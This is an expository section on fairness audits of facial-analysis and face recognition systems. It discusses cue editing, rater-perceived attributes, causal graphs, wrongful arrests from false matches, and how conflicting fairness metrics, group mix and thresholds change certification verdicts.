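### Visible cues, perceived attributes and explicit graphs

Auditors have responded to the difficulty in different ways, and each response narrows what an audit can claim.

Denton and colleagues edit only visible cues. They refused to edit CelebA's "Male" attribute because the dataset treats gender as binary and obvious from a picture, and reporting results for it would tacitly endorse that division. They also note that celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression. An edit towards "male" would change several features that a particular culture reads as masculine, and could reinforce the idea that men and women ought to look the way that culture expects.

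Editing only a cue such as a beard shows how the classifier responds to beards, but doesn't show how it treats men. To draw a conclusion about men, the auditor would also need to know who has a beard and how the classifier responds to everything else that differs between the groups. Testing cues separately can also miss their combined effect. Suppose a face scores 0.60 and each of four cues lowers its logit by 0.2. Any one cue reduces the score to 0.55, which leaves the label unchanged at a threshold of 0.5, but all four together reduce it to 0.40, which changes the label. If members of one group usually have all four cues, testing them one at a time would hide a serious disparity.

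Balakrishnan and colleagues studied attributes as human raters perceive them. This suits a classifier, which also has only the picture to work from, and generated faces have no gender identity or ancestry that the raters could get wrong. But the audit can't support claims about how people identify themselves, and it uses the raters' judgments as the standard of correctness. If a gender classifier and the raters would both mistake a certain kind of woman for a man, the audit counts the classifier's answer as correct.

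Dash and colleagues instead publish a causal graph, so that a critic can dispute a particular arrow. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, for example, a critic could add an arrow from sex to hair length, and edits to sex would then have to change the hair too. This makes the disagreement precise but does not resolve it, because data cannot determine which graph is right. Jung and colleagues concede that specifying a causal model for the real world is often infeasible. Anyone who draws such a graph also assumes modularity, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

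For most practical audits, the most defensible option seems to be editing specific cues and reporting each by name. An auditor can then add combinations of cues that commonly occur together. People with different views about gender can all check a claim like "Adding a beard and a heavier jaw changed the label on 5% of faces."

### Tasks that equal scores cannot justify

Some critics object to the task itself, regardless of how well a classifier performs it. Denton and colleagues write that some kinds of facial analysis can perpetuate and amplify injustice even if the classifier performs equally well across groups. They name face recognition and gender classification as areas with great potential for abuse, and chose smile detection for their own study because it has benign uses, such as picking the best photograph from a series. They also insist that their classifier detects a facial expression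 and not happiness, since inferring an emotion from a face would need separate evidence.

Scoring attractiveness is a clear example. Even if Dash and colleagues had removed the advantage their "attractive" classifier gave pale skin, it would still have ranked people by the taste of whoever labelled CelebA. An employer who used the classifier to choose between applicants would be treating them badly even if every group had the same average score.

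Equal error rates in gender classification can also hide which people are mislabelled. Suppose that a service mislabels 1% of women and 1% of men, and that most of the mislabelled people are transgender. Comparing women with men would show no gap. A service that offers only "female" and "male" cannot label a non-binary person correctly, however accurately it classifies women and men, and a dataset with the same two labels cannot record the mistake.

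In *There is an elephant in the room* (2022), Valdivia, Corbera Serrajòrdia and Swianiewicz make the broader complaint that biometrics, the field that identifies people from physical characteristics, has adopted measures of algorithmic fairness while remaining untroubled by public concern about the racialised use of its technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that, by March 2026, mistaken face recognition had been linked to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people. One man, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. Between 2012 and 2020, false matches also led staff at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to confront customers as suspected shoplifters, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods.

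The number of people wrongly flagged depends as much on where a company installs its cameras as on the error rate. If a system wrongly flags one visitor in 10,000 regardless of race, but scans 300,000 visitors in one neighbourhood and 100,000 in another, it will wrongly flag about 30 people in the first and 10 in the second. An auditor could not detect this difference by testing the system on edited pairs of images.

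Auditing an objectionable system can still be useful. If changing someone's hair colour changes their score for "trustworthy", that is a good reason to doubt that the score measures trustworthiness at all. The danger is in treating a good result as permission to use the system. Denton and colleagues consider their kind of analysis insufficient by itself and want it to be part of a wider process in which people also ask whether to deploy a system and who should control it.

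### Pass-or-fail audits when metrics disagree

A certifier, unlike a researcher, has to turn all the results into one verdict. In *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, Sanon (October 2026) reported that the testing company Fime and academic partners had concluded that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition. They evaluated 19 metrics under varied real-world conditions, according to Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*. Different metrics can lead to different conclusions, and the right metric depends on the type of bias in question.

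The disagreement can arise even with ordinary metrics. In the invented example below, two systems each serve two groups of equal size. The percentages are false non-match rates, which measure how often a system fails to recognise that two pictures show the same person.

| System | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference | Group 2 compared with the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4 points | 33% worse |
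| Q | 3.6% | 4.8% | 1.2 points | 14% worse |

*Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, describes a rule in the digital identity guidelines of the US standards agency NIST that no group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. System P would fail this test and system Q would pass, even though everyone is better off with P, including the group it serves worse. A rule that instead limited the difference between groups to one percentage point would reverse both results.

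This also happens with real systems. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) compares five face recognition classifiers across four racial groups and two genders, and finds that different measures of bias rank them differently. A ratio emphasizes gaps between small error rates, whereas a difference emphasizes gaps that affect many people. Which matters more depends on how an error affects someone. A ratio may be appropriate for false matches that can lead to an arrest, because even a rare error is serious.

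The verdict can also depend on the mix of people tested. If Group 2 makes up 80% of them, system P's overall error rate rises to 0.72%. Group 2's error rate is then only 11% higher than the overall rate, so P passes even though it hasn't changed.

With more groups, someone also has to decide how to combine the results. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond base metric*, call this an additional and often overlooked step in assessing subgroups defined by several attributes. Suppose one system has an error rate of 1% in five subgroups and 4% in a sixth, while another has 1% in three subgroups and 3% in the other three. The largest difference between any two subgroups is 3 points for the first system and 2 for the second, but the average difference over all 15 pairs is 1.0 points for the first and 1.2 for the second. A certifier would therefore prefer the second system if judging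 by the largest difference, but the first if judging by the average.

A vendor can also get a more favourable result by choosing how the threshold is set. *A Study of Bias Estimation in Biometric Systems* compares metrics at different thresholds, with certification in mind. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) explains that the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 recommends applying one threshold to everybody. For comparison, it also reports older metrics that give each group the threshold that maximises its own accuracy, but it strongly discourages their future use because they make a system look fairer than it is. If the deployed system uses one threshold, its users will not get the accuracy measured with separate thresholds.

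The standard calls for differences and ratios between groups' error rates but prescribes no single fairness metric, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), so a certifier who needs a single number must choose one. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate uses the largest gaps between groups in false matches and false non-matches. GARBE uses the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Other metrics compare the distributions of similarity scores before any threshold turns them into decisions.

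When errors are rare, chance can also make an even system look uneven. Take a system with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for every group. In 100,000 independent comparisons, a group would average 10 false matches, but it would have 13 or more about 21% of the time. An auditor who applied the 25% rule to the raw counts of six groups would therefore fail this system about three times in four. Testing ten times as many comparisons would make such failures rare, but real comparisons often reuse the same faces and so provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

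Buyers may infer far more from a pass than the test supports. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies biometric products. In *Bias in biometric identity systems still exists, but it is manageable*, Shikiar likens its programme to "a gold star or a seal of approval" that a system is fair and safe. A more informative certificate would give the error rates and number of comparisons for each group, as well as the threshold and the rule used to reach the verdict. For a classifier tested with edited images, it would also list which attributes the edits changed and which they held fixed. A buyer could then see, for example, that a hair-colour classifier had passed a test that varied beards and jawlines but not hair length, and could ask about the effect of hair length.
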